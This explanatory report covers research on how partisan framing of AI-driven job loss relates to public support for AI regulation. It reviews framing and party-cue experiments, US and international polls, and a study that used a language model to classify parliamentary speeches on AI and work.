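# How Partisan Framing of AI Job Loss Affects Public Support for AI Regulation

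## What are frames and party cues, and how are their effects measured?

Artificial intelligence (AI) now does some of the work that companies used to pay people for. Some politicians present this change as a threat to workers, some as a source of growth, and some as a race with China. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (Chueri and Törnberg, 2026), a study of parliamentary speeches, contrasts US Senator Bernie Sanders with Singapore's government. In October 2025 Sanders released a report warning that almost 100 million people in the United States could lose their jobs to AI and automation within ten years. Singapore has made AI adoption a centrepiece of its economic strategy. Political scientists want to know whether descriptions like these change public support for regulating AI, giving money to people who lose work, adopting AI faster or doing nothing.

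A frame is a way of presenting an issue that stresses some considerations over others. For example, a politician can present the same welfare proposal as a fight against poverty or as a strain on the budget. According to *When Can Political Parties Lead Public Opinion?* (Slothuus, 2010), experiments have found that people form different opinions of such a proposal depending on which version they read. Frames often also include a diagnosis of the problem and a remedy.

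### One fact in three frames

A job-loss frame presents AI mainly as a threat to employment, wages or the quality of work. Suppose AI software can handle most of the calls to a bank's call centre. A politician using this frame might say, "AI can handle most of a bank's calls, and the bank will use it to throw thousands of people out of work." The diagnosis is that employers are replacing people to save money. The remedy could be a limit on replacing them, or an income for those who lose their jobs.

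An opponent of regulation might prefer an opportunity frame, which presents AI mainly as a source of productivity, growth and better jobs: "AI can handle most of a bank's calls, so the staff can spend their time on customers with hard problems, and earn more for it." In this frame, the danger is that firms adopt AI too slowly, and the natural remedies are investment, tax credits and training.

In a race frame, AI is mainly a contest with a rival country, usually China: "AI can handle most of a bank's calls, and if our banks don't use it, China's will." The problem in this frame is national weakness. Politicians who use it usually want to build and adopt AI faster at home and drop rules that slow domestic companies.

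Two politicians can give the same warning about the call centre but propose different remedies, such as a robot tax (a tax on firms that replace workers with machines) or retraining. Chueri and Törnberg therefore record a speaker's diagnosis separately from the speaker's response. Similarly, an experiment that shows people a warning about layoffs with a robot tax attached tests the combined effect of the warning and the tax.

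### The content and the messenger

Voters usually hear a frame from an identifiable source. When a Democratic senator warns about layoffs, listeners hear the warning and also learn that a Democrat is giving it. Information about which party or leader backs a position is a party cue, and people may use it instead of judging the position itself. A Democratic voter who hears the senator may therefore come to favour a robot tax because the argument is persuasive, or because the senator belongs to the voter's party. These two effects are hard to separate in ordinary politics because parties mostly choose frames that fit their ideology.

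Slothuus and de Vreese (2010), in *Political Parties, Motivated Reasoning and Issue Framing Effects*, tested whether a frame's effect depends on which party promotes it. In one of their two experiments, Danish respondents read an article in favour of letting private companies provide more of the home care for old people. The text was identical except for the party it named, which was either the Social Democrats or the Liberals. People were more likely to follow a frame when their own party promoted it. This bias was stronger on issues at the centre of party conflict and among people who knew more about politics.

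Slothuus also studied a case in which the party stayed the same and the message changed. In April 2005 Denmark's Social Democrats elected a new leader, Helle Thorning-Schmidt, who reversed the party's stand on early retirement benefits. The party had defended the benefits as help for worn-out workers, but now argued that an ageing population made reform necessary. A national election survey happened to be interviewing people before and after the reversal, which gave Slothuus something close to an experiment. The party moved its supporters, but they judged the new argument against their own beliefs about the problem, and those who saw the problem differently were more reluctant to follow. Slothuus takes this as evidence that a message's content matters even to loyal voters. However, the party changed its policy along with its argument, so its supporters received a new party cue as well as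 a new frame. This makes the two effects harder to separate than in an experiment that changes only the party's name.

A study that varies only the argument cannot show how the messenger affects support. Suppose people read an unsigned warning about call-centre layoffs, and support for a rule rises by 6 points. Researchers could not predict from this what would happen if a Democratic senator gave the same warning, because support might rise by 10 points among Democrats and fall among Republicans. A study that varies only the party's name on one fixed text measures the label's effect for that text, but not whether a job-loss argument is more persuasive than an opportunity argument. To measure both effects, researchers need at least four versions, pairing each of two arguments with each of two party names. Researchers disagree about how much people rely on party cues instead of their own judgement.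 In *Elite Influence on Public Opinion in an Informed Electorate*, Bullock (2011) found that people who had some information about a policy relied on it at least as much as on their party's position.

### Salience and issue ownership

Salience is how much weight voters give an issue compared with other issues. It differs from support, since a voter can tell a pollster that a robot tax is a good idea and never think of it again. The usual measure, as the political science site Good Authority explains, is an open question about the most important problem facing the country, though some researchers doubt that the answers predict votes well. *A review of public issue salience* (Dennison, 2019) concluded that the concept remains underspecified, so interpreting a claim that AI has become "salient" requires knowing what the pollster asked.

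Issue ownership is a party's reputation among voters for handling an issue better than other parties. Pollsters typically ask which party would best handle a given problem. *Three concepts of issue competence* includes a German example, which asks which party is best at creating new jobs. In Petrocik's theory, set out in *Issue Ownership in Presidential Elections, with a 1980 Case-Study* (1996), candidates emphasise the issues on which voters already rate them above their opponents.

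This gives politicians a reason to care about which frame for AI prevails. American voters have traditionally rated Democrats higher on welfare and Republicans higher on national defence. Campaigns about layoffs and about the race with China could therefore help different parties, even if both concern the same software.

### What people might want done

Chueri and Törnberg sort politicians' proposals about AI and work into four groups by purpose. Compensation offsets losses, training helps workers adapt, enablement and investment speed up AI adoption, and regulation and restriction set the pace and terms on which employers adopt it. For studying public opinion, regulation has to be split into rules on AI developers and rules on employers, because wanting one is different from wanting the other. Inaction also needs its own category, since it is what happens when voters oppose intervention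 or do not press for it.

| Response | What it does | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Safety rules | Place requirements on advanced AI itself | Testing before release, licensing, a pause |
| Deployment restrictions | Limit how employers use AI | Robot tax, notice of layoffs, bans on replacing certain workers |
| Redistribution | Transfers income or benefits to people who lose out | Unemployment insurance, basic income |
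| Training | Prepares workers for changed or different jobs | Reskilling, lifelong learning, AI literacy |
| Enablement | Uses public money and policy to speed up adoption | Investment, infrastructure, tax credits |
| Inaction | Adds no new public intervention | Leaving adoption to the market |

A government can do several of these at once, for instance by subsidising AI and requiring notice of layoffs in the same year. The table sorts proposals by what they act on, whatever their supporters' motives, so a pause on training more powerful models counts as a safety rule even if a trade union demands it to protect jobs. Some proposals still fit badly. Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill for a federal moratorium on new AI data centres, which would slow AI development much as a pause would, but acts on buildings.

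Poll questions often combine safety rules with restrictions on deployment. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked people in seven countries how far they agreed, on a scale from 1 to 7, that "AI requires regulation". An engineer who fears that a future model could help someone build a weapon and a translator who fears for next month's income could both answer 7. The engineer wants testing before release, while the translator wants publishers to stop replacing translators and may have no opinion on testing. If a message about job loss raises the average answer, the question can't show which kind of rule gained support. A politician who reads the rise as a mandate for licensing AI companies may be counting people who only wanted notice of layoffs.

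### How a survey experiment works

An ordinary poll is a poor way to find out whether a message changes minds. People who have heard many warnings about AI and jobs may well support more regulation than other people, but they may also follow the news more closely, or have sought out the warnings because they already distrusted AI. A randomised survey experiment avoids this problem by choosing at random who receives the message.

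In an invented example, researchers randomly assign 2,000 adults to two groups of 1,000. The treated group reads a short warning about AI and layoffs, and the control group does not. Both groups then say whether the law should make companies give six months' notice before replacing staff with AI. In the control group 600 people (60%) support the rule, and in the treated group 660 (66%) do. Because the assignment is random, the groups should be alike on average in age, party and everything else. The gap of 6 percentage points therefore estimates the effect of the warning, called the treatment effect.

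Chance can also put a few more supporters of the rule into one group than the other, so the estimate comes with an interval. The standard error, which measures how much the gap would vary from sample to sample by luck, is

√(0.60 × 0.40 / 1,000 + 0.66 × 0.34 / 1,000) ≈ 0.022,

or about 2.2 points. Going 1.96 standard errors either side of 6 gives a 95% interval of roughly 2 to 10 points. If the researchers ran the whole survey many times over, about 95 in every 100 intervals calculated this way would contain the true effect. Zero lies outside the interval, so luck alone is an unlikely explanation for the gap. Still, the data are compatible with a feeble effect of 2 points and with a large one of 10.

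The 6 points are also a net figure. The warning may have persuaded 6 people in every 100 and put nobody off, or persuaded 14 and put off 8. The second pattern is quite possible with partisan messages, so researchers often calculate the effect for each party separately. These estimates are less precise. If half of each group are Democrats and half Republicans, each party's effect depends on 500 people per group, and the interval widens to about 6 points either side. For the difference between the two parties' effects, it is about 8 points either side. So if the estimated effect was 9 points for Democrats and 3 for Republicans, the researchers could not rule out that the warning worked equally well on both.

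FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) reports three experiments that used this method, with a total of 7,867 US adults. The institute's researchers randomly assigned people to see one of several short messages about AI or no message, and those given a message had to keep it on the screen for at least 30 seconds. The researchers combined related answers into scores from 0 to 100, so an effect is a difference in scores and does not translate directly into a share of people who changed their minds. The messages dealt with bias in AI systems, so the results don't show how people respond to warnings about jobs.

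Respondents who must read a message for thirty seconds give it more attention than most political messages get, so experimental effects tend to be larger than real ones. The effects can also be smaller, because many respondents have heard about AI and job loss before the survey. Researchers then measure only the effect of one more warning, which could be close to zero even if years of earlier warnings had changed opinion a lot.

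Research on AI also often uses conjoint experiments and latent class analysis. In a conjoint experiment, such as the one on features of AI regulation in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, people choose between options whose features vary at random, for example two AI laws that differ in who enforces them and what they cover. The researchers can then calculate how much each feature raises or lowers the chance that people pick an option. Latent class analysis is a statistical method that sorts people into groups by their pattern of answers, such as those who want both safety rules and redistribution and those who want neither. It involves no random message. The researcher chooses how many groups to look for and what to call them, so a label like "worried moderates" partly reflects the researcher's judgment.

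### When people hear both sides

Many framing experiments show people only one side of the argument, but in a campaign the other side responds. Dennis Chong and James Druckman (2007) ran experiments on urban growth and on an extremist group's right to hold a rally, and varied whether people read frames from one side or both. Framing effects were smaller, but still present, when people read both sides, and a frame's quality mattered more than how often people saw it. Amsalem and Zoizner (2022), in *Real, but Limited*, combined 138 framing experiments and found medium-sized effects on political attitudes, small effects in studies where frames competed, and negligible effects on behaviour. A 6-point gain from a warning about AI layoffs shown alone is therefore best read as the warning's effect before opponents respond with arguments about economic growth or competition with China.

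Frames may have even less effect on an issue that parties have fought over for years. *Reality Bites* (Bechtel et al., 2015) reports a survey experiment run during a heated Swiss referendum on immigration. Voters responded to frames and party cues by falling back on their existing party loyalties, whichever side the message supported. The dispute over AI and jobs is much newer, so frames may affect opinion more now than they will once voters have learned where their parties stand.

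## What do people in different countries think about AI, jobs and regulation?

Most Americans expect AI to cause job losses, think it is developing too fast and want the government to do more about it. People in other rich countries mostly expect job losses too, while people in some poorer ones are more hopeful. Polls are consistent on these points but much less so on the gap between Democrats and Republicans, which ranges from 7 percentage points to more than 20 depending on the question.

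### What Americans expect and want

In late September 2026, the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research interviewed 2,140 US adults. As Labow reported in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), 64% said AI was developing too quickly, 8% said too slowly, and about a quarter thought the pace was right. AP-NORC also asked how important various goals should be in the government's approach to AI. According to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), about 8 in 10 adults called protecting workers extremely or very important, and about as many said the same of keeping AI under human control. About half gave promoting innovation that rating, and slightly fewer gave it to competing with China. People could call every goal very important, so these figures don't show how much innovation they would give up to protect workers.

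The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed 1,330 adult citizens in February and March 2026 for *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact*. In the survey, 65% said the government had done too little to regulate AI, and 8% said it had done too much. People who expected AI to have a very negative effect on the country were more likely to say "too little" (83%), but 43% of those who expected a very positive effect also said so.

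Verasight's *What Do American Voters Think About AI Regulation?* (April 2026) surveyed 2,840 registered voters and found that 57% wanted significant government regulation, 34% wanted some, and 9% wanted a minimum. But when asked who should be primarily responsible for AI safety, only 28% chose the government, while 43% chose the companies that develop AI and 26% chose an independent third party. So many voters seem to want the government to make rules and the companies to carry most of the responsibility for following them.

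Among the voters Verasight surveyed, 78% agreed that AI will increase unemployment. Far fewer people worry about their own jobs. Annenberg found that 41% of employed people were somewhat or very worried about losing their job or some of their hours to AI. Worry about the economy or society as a whole, which political scientists call sociotropic concern, often shapes political views more than worry about one's own job does. Pew Research Center's *More Americans think AI will take people’s jobs than 2 years ago* reports that 71% of adults in June 2026 expected fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. Only 5% expected more jobs.

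AI is still not a leading issue for voters. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) describes a September poll of 1,502 registered voters in which half said AI was moving too fast, yet AI came last on a list of 13 issues they cared about. The poll's sponsor was a new organisation launched by Alex Bores, a former congressional candidate whom the AI industry had opposed, so it probably did not want AI to come last.

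### How far apart are Democrats and Republicans?

Several other polls help measure the party gap. In an April 2025 national poll by political scientists at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, 58% of Americans agreed that the government should strictly regulate AI (Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues, *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*). Roser's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (2026) gives party figures from Pew's June 2026 survey of 3,488 adults. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) covers a September poll on how serious people think AI's risks are. Da Costa's *61% of Democrats Fear AI Job Loss, Compared To 47% of Republicans* reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 4,531 Americans.

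| What respondents said | Democrats | Republicans | Gap (points) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI will increase unemployment | 81% | 74% | 7 | Verasight |
| More concerned than excited about AI | 56% | 49% | 7 | Roser |
| Government should regulate AI significantly | 65% | 54% | 11 | Verasight |
| Government should regulate AI strictly | 66% | 54% | 12 | Eichen and colleagues |
| Concerned about AI's threat to jobs | 61% | 47% | 14 | da Costa |
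| Worried about own job or hours (employed people) | 50% | 32% | 18 | Annenberg Public Policy Center |
| AI is developing too fast | 76% | 54% | 22 | Labow |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | 77% | 53% | 24 | Annenberg Public Policy Center |
| AI's risks are very serious | 53% | 29% | 24 | YouGov |
| Harris would have handled AI regulation better than Trump | 73% | 8% | 65 | Annenberg Public Policy Center |

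The partisan gap is small when the question is about a broad principle or a widely shared expectation. This is partly because so many people agree that the parties have little room to differ. In Verasight's survey, for example, 91% of voters wanted at least some regulation. When AP-NORC asked about a list of goals, similar shares of Democrats and Republicans gave high priority to human control of AI, protecting workers and promoting innovation.

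The partisan gap is wider on questions about how strongly people feel. Republicans and Democrats may both think AI is risky, but Democrats are much more likely to call the risks very serious. The gap also widens when people have to choose between goals that the parties already disagree about. In the AP-NORC poll, Republicans were more likely to give high priority to economic growth and to competing with countries like China, while Democrats were more likely to give high priority to limiting environmental harm. Answers about the pace of AI probably reflect differences in both strength of feeling and priorities, since someone who worries about China has a reason to want AI to develop quickly.

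Questions about the government's record also widen the partisan gap, because in 2026 the government is Donald Trump's. A Democrat who says it has done "too little" may be thinking about AI, Trump or both. When a question names politicians, the answers mostly reflect party. Even so, when Annenberg asked whether Kamala Harris, the Democrat whom Trump beat in 2024, would have done better than Trump on eight issues, the partisan gap was smallest on AI regulation, at 65 points. It was 75 or 76 points on immigration, inflation and the economy. Neither party has much of a reputation on AI yet. AP-NORC found that 23% of adults trust the Democrats more to handle it, 21% trust the Republicans more and 39% trust neither.

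Eichen and colleagues describe the two parties as agreeing on regulation, which understates a 12-point gap. They also report that party had no significant effect once they controlled for race, education, gender, income, ideology and age. But ideology and party overlap heavily in the United States. If Democrats want stricter rules because they are more liberal, a model that holds ideology constant will attribute that difference to ideology and show little effect of party, even though the gap between Democrats and Republicans remains.

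Annenberg's 1,330 respondents probably include 500 to 600 people from each party, so its party gaps have a margin of error of at least 6 points either way. Sampling error is too small to explain a 24-point gap, but it could explain the narrow majority of Republicans (53%) who want more regulation.

The partisan gap in concern about AI has also reversed, even though overall concern has barely changed since 2023. Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing* (2025) reports that Republicans were about 15 points more likely than Democrats to be concerned in 2021 and 2023, and that the parties were level in 2025. By June 2026, Democrats were 7 points more likely to be concerned. Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* shows that the share of all adults who are more concerned than excited rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023 and has stayed between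 50% and 52% since then.

Trump's return to office in January 2025 may have caused this shift, and data on trust in the government fit that explanation. In 2025, Pew Research Center found that 54% of Republicans but only 36% of Democrats trusted the US to regulate AI effectively. Pew's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* also reports more trust among Republicans in February 2026, and describes this as a reversal. But polls taken a year or more apart can't separate the effect of a new president from other changes over that time, including in AI itself.

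### What the wording of a question does

Roser compared five recent US surveys, all with random samples, that used different questions to measure people's overall view of AI. In all five, more Americans were negative than positive. The positive share varied widely, mainly because some pollsters offered a middle answer. Pew let people say they were equally concerned and excited, and 37% did, while 52% were more concerned than excited and 9% were more excited than concerned. When Quinnipiac asked whether AI would do more good or more harm, 34% said good and 55% said harm.

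Verasight asked whether AI's benefits outweigh its harms and reported no middle group, with 48% choosing benefits. A journalist could report that 9%, 34% or 48% of Americans are positive about AI and cite a real poll for each. The polls differ in question substance, question format, dates and samples, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of wording as an experiment would. Roser's conclusion that the balance is negative is much better supported than any single percentage.

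The same problem affects predictions about jobs. Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* reports a survey by Bentley University and Gallup in which nearly 8 in 10 adults expected AI to reduce the number of US jobs over the next decade. Pew's figure was 71% over 20 years. The gap more likely arises because Pew let people say they weren't sure, which 14% did, than because people expect more job losses in ten years than in twenty. Among Pew respondents who gave a definite answer, about 83% expected fewer jobs. Verasight's 78% is the share who agreed with a statement, and survey researchers have long known that some people tend to agree with whatever statement they read.

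Pollsters can also combine answers to get a higher number. In a Quinnipiac poll of September 2026, 73% of Americans were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, but this total combines the 38% who were very concerned with the 35% who were somewhat concerned. The wording of a question can favour one side, too. The poll for Bores's organisation found that voters in both parties want the public to decide the future of AI, but the alternative it offered was billionaires in Silicon Valley.

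Poll results can depend as much on who answers as on what the pollster asks. Roser leaves out polls that anyone can sign up for, and cites one in which a fifth of US adults under 30 agreed with a statement calling the Holocaust a myth. Only 3% agreed when Pew put the statement to a panel it had recruited at random.

### Hopes and fears in other countries

Pew asked about AI and jobs in 37 countries in 2026, and overall more people expected AI to cause job losses than job growth (Lippert, *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*, 2026). *Люди по всему миру рассказали, чего они ожидают от ИИ* (АПН, 2026), a Russian news agency's summary, lists the countries where the most people expected job losses: Australia and South Korea (76% each), the United States (71%), Greece (68%), Britain and Canada (61% each) and France (60%). Nigeria was the only country where more people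 expected job growth than job losses, by 27% to 26%.

People in high-income countries were more likely than people in middle-income ones to expect job losses from AI, according to Southern's *More People Expect AI To Cut Jobs Than Add Them, Pew Finds* (2026). Moira Fagan, a researcher at Pew, linked this to people in richer countries having heard or read more about AI, and said that people who know more about it are more likely to expect job losses (The News International, *Do people trust China more than the US on AI?*, 2026). The mix of jobs may also matter. GZERO Media (2026), writing about a separate multi-country poll, connected worry in advanced economies with white-collar and entry-level work, which today's AI can do more easily than farm work.

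Views also differ by age. In Canada, France, India, Indonesia and several other countries, adults under 35 were more afraid than older people that AI would take jobs. Young Americans used to be less worried than older ones, but in Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the US are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), 55% of Americans under 30 were more concerned than excited about AI, the first time a majority of that group had been.

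Five days after Pew's report, Gallup published a poll with a much more positive headline, also from 37 countries. In 34 of them, more adults expressed positive feelings about AI than negative ones, according to Chalfant's *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (2026). In Pew's survey, a median of 37% of people across countries were more concerned than excited, and 41% were equally concerned and excited. Both results can be right, because someone can have positive feelings about AI and still be more worried than excited about its spread, and because each organisation chose its own countries.

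Gallup and Pew agree that people in rich countries worry more about AI. Gallup found that wealthy countries with many daily AI users tended to fear more for the future, which it calls the "Paradox of the Worried West" (Gault, 2026, *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*). *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI*, from the polling company Ipsos, also placed Americans among the most pessimistic. Most Americans in its data thought AI's effect on society today was mixed, but 35% called it negative and only 10% positive. People in some less wealthy countries worry too. In Pew's survey, 52% of Brazilians were more concerned than excited, the same share as in the United States.

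### An experiment on what kind of rules people want

Most of these polls ask about feelings or expectations, and few ask people in different countries what kind of regulation they want. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Magnus Lundgren and Jonas Tallberg asked this using a conjoint experiment in December 2025. They surveyed 14,239 adults, with at least 2,000 each in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States.

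Each person saw nine pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI, three each about the workplace, policing and warfare. Before each set of three, they read a short text on the benefits and risks of AI in that area. The proposals varied at random in their purpose (strengthening people's safety against AI harms or strengthening technological innovation), who wrote them (government authorities or technology firms) and whether they applied nationally or internationally. People picked the proposal they preferred from each pair and rated both from 1 to 7.

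Proposals for safety won about 56% of the time and proposals for innovation about 44%. These figures understate the preference, because in about 43% of pairs both proposals had the same purpose, so purpose could not affect the choice. Without those pairs, safety beat innovation by roughly 60% to 40%. People also preferred government to technology firms and international to national rules, but these preferences were about a quarter as large, roughly 53% to 47% head to head. Even the less popular options scored above the midpoint of the rating scale, so people seem to prefer a regulation they like less to none at all.

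The averages hide some sharp differences between countries.

| Country | Agreement that AI requires regulation (1–7) | Safety or innovation | Government or technology firms | National or international |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 5.59 | No significant preference | Government | National |
| United Kingdom | 5.54 | Safety, strongly | Government | International |
| United States | 5.40 | Safety, strongly | Government | No clear preference |
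| Germany | 5.30 | Safety, strongly | Government | International |
| Brazil | 5.28 | Safety | Firms, slightly | International |
| South Africa | 5.07 | Safety | No significant preference | International |
| India | 4.77 | Safety, modestly | No significant preference | International |

China and the United States, the two leading AI powers, are the only countries where people did not favour international rules. In the workplace pairs, which matter most for jobs, people across the seven countries had no clear preference between government and firms, and they still chose safety over innovation. However, "people's safety against AI harms" is vague, and in a workplace question some people may have taken it to mean safety from layoffs rather than the testing or licensing of advanced AI.

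The survey has some weaknesses. Lundgren and Tallberg used online panels of the kind that Roser avoided, with quotas for age, gender and education. The British, Indian and South African samples included few people with little education, so the researchers gave some of them more than 16 times the weight of an average respondent. About 4 in 10 people failed a demanding attention check, but excluding them barely changed the results.

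#### Why ideology and occupation did not matter

The researchers also found more agreement that AI requires regulation among people who were older, more educated or had higher incomes, and among those who knew more about AI or thought it was riskier. Agreement did not depend on ideology, trust in government or occupation. Lundgren and Tallberg had predicted that people on the left would more strongly prefer government regulation to rules written by firms, but this prediction failed too.

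These results don't necessarily contradict the party gaps in American polls, because they measure something different. The researchers placed people on a left–right scale using three questions about income equality, public ownership and government responsibility, not party loyalty. They also combined all seven countries, so a left–right divide in one country could disappear in the average. By contrast, Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025), in *Understanding support for AI regulation*, analysed an older German telephone survey of 1,506 people from June 2023, using a statistical model of which answers depend on which others. They found that support for legal requirements on AI depended strongly on political alignment, measured by voting intention, and on whether people thought the EU's planned rules were adequate. Views on AI may differ by party even when people's economic beliefs make little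 difference.

Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that worry about losing jobs to AI is spread across the workforce and not concentrated in certain occupations. Their evidence for this is weaker than it looks because they sorted occupations into only four broad categories. A translator and a surgeon could easily fall into the same category, though AI threatens their jobs very differently.

### Do job worry and demand for rules go together?

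People who fear AI more are also more likely to want it regulated, both in Annenberg's survey and in the seven-country experiment. People who expected AI to affect them personally also had a stronger preference for safety over innovation. Worry about jobs is less closely linked to support for regulation. In Verasight's survey, 78% of voters expected more unemployment and 57% wanted significant regulation, so at least 21% expected more unemployment without wanting significant regulation. Some of them may favour compensation or training instead, or think the government would make things worse.

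Worry about jobs and support for regulation match only roughly across countries. Both are high in the United States and Britain, but Americans are 10 points more likely to expect job losses, while Britons agree slightly more that AI requires regulation. China has the highest support for regulation but almost no preference for safety over innovation, which suggests that many Chinese people want rules for reasons other than fear. Chinese respondents also rated every proposal higher than people elsewhere did, so part of the difference may come from how they use a 7-point scale.

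Expecting job losses does not always mean disliking AI. South Korea is tied as the most pessimistic country about jobs, and 54% of South Koreans expect AI to widen the gap between rich and poor. Yet more of them are excited than concerned about AI in daily life. Brazilians are as concerned as Americans, but they slightly prefer rules written by technology firms.

Even where worry about job losses and support for regulation go together, one may not cause the other. People who know more about AI are more likely both to expect job losses and to want regulation, so knowledge could explain part of the link. Polls like these cannot test causation, but Battiston and colleagues did so with an experiment in three countries.

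Worried people may also doubt that their government can regulate AI. Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025) summarises a Pew survey from that year in which 55% of people across 25 countries had at least some trust in their own country to regulate AI. In Greece, where 68% now expect AI to lead to job losses, only 22% did.

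## How do parties and news media describe AI job loss?

In parliamentary debates about AI and work, most politicians describe AI as an opportunity, and only radical-left parties overwhelmingly describe it as a threat. In the United States, the disagreement does not follow party lines. Bernie Sanders and the Republican senator Josh Hawley both warn of mass unemployment, while President Trump and much of the AI industry promise new jobs. There is much less evidence on news coverage, because researchers have rarely separated stories about jobs from stories about AI's other risks.

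### How researchers studied 33 parliaments

The broadest evidence on parties comes from Chueri and Törnberg, who collected 1,514,950 speeches from 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026. The sample ranges from Kenya and Chile to Japan and the United States, but it does not represent all parliaments because they chose countries whose official records they could split into individual speeches.

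A search for words about AI and automation in many languages found 19,411 speeches. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google language model, then classified each one by whether it connected AI to work, which left 5,317. Of these, 3,076 made the connection directly, for instance by discussing wages or layoffs, and the rest made it more loosely, for instance through productivity.

For each speech, the model recorded up to two diagnoses (threat, opportunity, or both) and up to two proposed responses. The researchers did not give the model the speaker's party, although a speech that praises or attacks a party by name strongly suggests it.

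To check the model, the lead human coder labelled 538 speeches. The coder and the model agreed 97.8% of the time on whether a speech concerned AI and work. The model's F1 scores were 0.89 for diagnoses and 0.88 for responses. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls when the model adds a label the person did not give or misses one the person did. A second person labelled 190 speeches chosen for their difficulty. On these, agreement on relevance fell to 85.8% and the F1 score for responses fell to 0.83. Errors of this size could noticeably change the share of a rare response, but not the order of the common ones. Any relevant speech that the word lists missed would not have reached the model.

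Parliaments still rarely discuss AI and work. Speeches that matched the word lists rose from 1.06% of all speeches in 2023 to 1.70% in early 2026, and the share of those that concerned work rose from 18.0% to 33.8%. AI and work therefore came up in about 1 speech in 520 in 2023 and 1 in 175 in early 2026.

### Which parties see a threat?

Chueri and Törnberg grouped parties with similar ideas across countries into families, such as the radical left, which includes Germany's Die Linke. They used a statistical model to estimate how often each family described AI as a threat or an opportunity in speeches with a clear diagnosis, allowing for differences between countries, parties and years.

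| Party family | Speeches describing a threat | Speeches describing an opportunity | Main response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radical left | About 90% | Under a third | Regulation and restriction |
| Greens | More than describe an opportunity | Fewer than describe a threat | Regulation and enablement about equally |
| Social democrats | About as many as describe an opportunity | About as many as describe a threat | Enablement |
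| Liberals, conservatives, Christian democrats | About a third | 80–86% | Enablement |
| Radical right | About a third, slightly more than the mainstream right | 80–86% | Enablement |

Party families differed much less in how often they raised the subject of AI and work. Liberals raised it most and greens and the radical left least, but the estimates overlap too much to be sure of the order.

The "threat" category in this study covers more than job loss. About 53% of the content of threat speeches concerned lost jobs and income, and about 20% concerned control over workers, such as monitoring by software. Another 15% concerned the danger of falling behind in the AI economy, which is closer to a race frame. Some of the right-wing speeches counted as threats may therefore have been calls to adopt AI faster.

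Politicians in the United States, Canada, Taiwan and Germany leaned strongly towards describing AI as an opportunity, while those in Spain, Chile, Belgium and Italy were among the more likely to describe it as a threat. The American and Canadian speeches contrast with public opinion, since most people in both countries expect AI to eliminate jobs. Chueri and Törnberg are cautious about calling this a gap in representation, because the surveys and speeches cover different people, countries and periods. Their comparison also required only 25 clearly classified speeches per country, so some national profiles may rest on very few.

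### What do politicians propose?

Over half of the responses that politicians proposed would speed up the adoption of AI.

| Response | Share of all proposals | Main topics within it |
|---|---|---|
| Enablement and investment | 55.2% | National growth and investment (39%); help with adoption and public-sector capacity (31%) |
| Regulation and restriction | 21.8% | Copyright and creative work (36%); protection against job losses (27%); rules designed to allow innovation (24%); software that manages workers (13%) |
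| Training | 20.6% | Retraining employees (46%); AI talent and research (29%); schools (26%) |
| Compensation | 2.3% | Income support (64%); shorter working hours (36%) |

About 27% of the regulation proposals, or roughly 6% of all proposals, concerned protection against job losses. A larger share concerned copyright, an older dispute that generative AI has revived. All party families proposed training at similar rates, probably because it suits parties that want faster AI adoption as well as those that want to protect workers from it.

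The low figure for compensation is surprising, because earlier research on automation led political scientists to expect a debate about how to support people who lose out. Chueri and Törnberg suggest that AI has not yet created a large, stable group of such people. The word lists may also miss some of the debate, such as when a politician defends unemployment benefits partly because of AI but doesn't mention AI or automation. The politicians who did link AI to compensation were mostly on the left. For example, a member of Canada's New Democratic Party argued in 2025 that AI can replace workers and tied this to employment insurance.

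Speeches that described a threat mostly proposed regulation, and speeches that described an opportunity overwhelmingly proposed enablement. This pattern explains the position of the social democrats, who give both kinds of speech. It doesn't show that the description leads to the proposal, since a politician who already wants a robot tax has good reason to warn of a threat.

### Why do governments sound more optimistic?

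Governing parties were more likely than opposition parties to describe AI as an opportunity and to propose policies that enable it, while opposition parties spoke more of threats and regulation. These differences remained after the researchers controlled for party family, country and year, but were smaller than the differences between party families.

Governing gives a party reasons to be optimistic about AI. Ministers have to answer for economic growth, they buy AI for public services, and many have published a national AI strategy they now need to defend. An opposition party can point to layoffs without having to prevent them. But parties that are more optimistic about technology may also be more likely to enter government, so comparing governing and opposition parties doesn't prove that taking office changes how a party talks.

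### Why doesn't the radical right take up the worry?

Radical-right parties, meaning nationalist, anti-immigration parties such as Alternative for Germany, talk about AI almost exactly as the mainstream right does. They might be expected to warn about it, because several studies have found that workers whose jobs are exposed to automation are more likely to support them.

Chueri and Törnberg attribute this to the themes that parties already use. Radical right parties often talk about national strength, sovereignty and the danger of falling behind, all of which are reasons to adopt AI. Protecting workers through unions and workplace rules fits their programmes less well. When these parties do address economically insecure voters, they tend to blame immigration or a corrupt elite.

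The speeches fit this explanation but don't rule out others. Radical-right parties may, for instance, see little to gain yet. Earlier automation mainly threatened factory and routine workers, many of whom vote for these parties, while generative AI also threatens office workers, who are less likely to support them. If layoffs spread to more of their voters, the parties might change their message. Chueri and Törnberg leave open whether the radical right will turn insecurity about AI into a nationalist politics of its own. Hawley's speeches are already an example of how that could sound in the United States.

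### American warnings from the left

The parliamentary study covers only lower houses, to keep countries comparable, so it leaves out the US Senate, where Sanders and Hawley sit. It also ends in April 2026, before much of the American debate took place.

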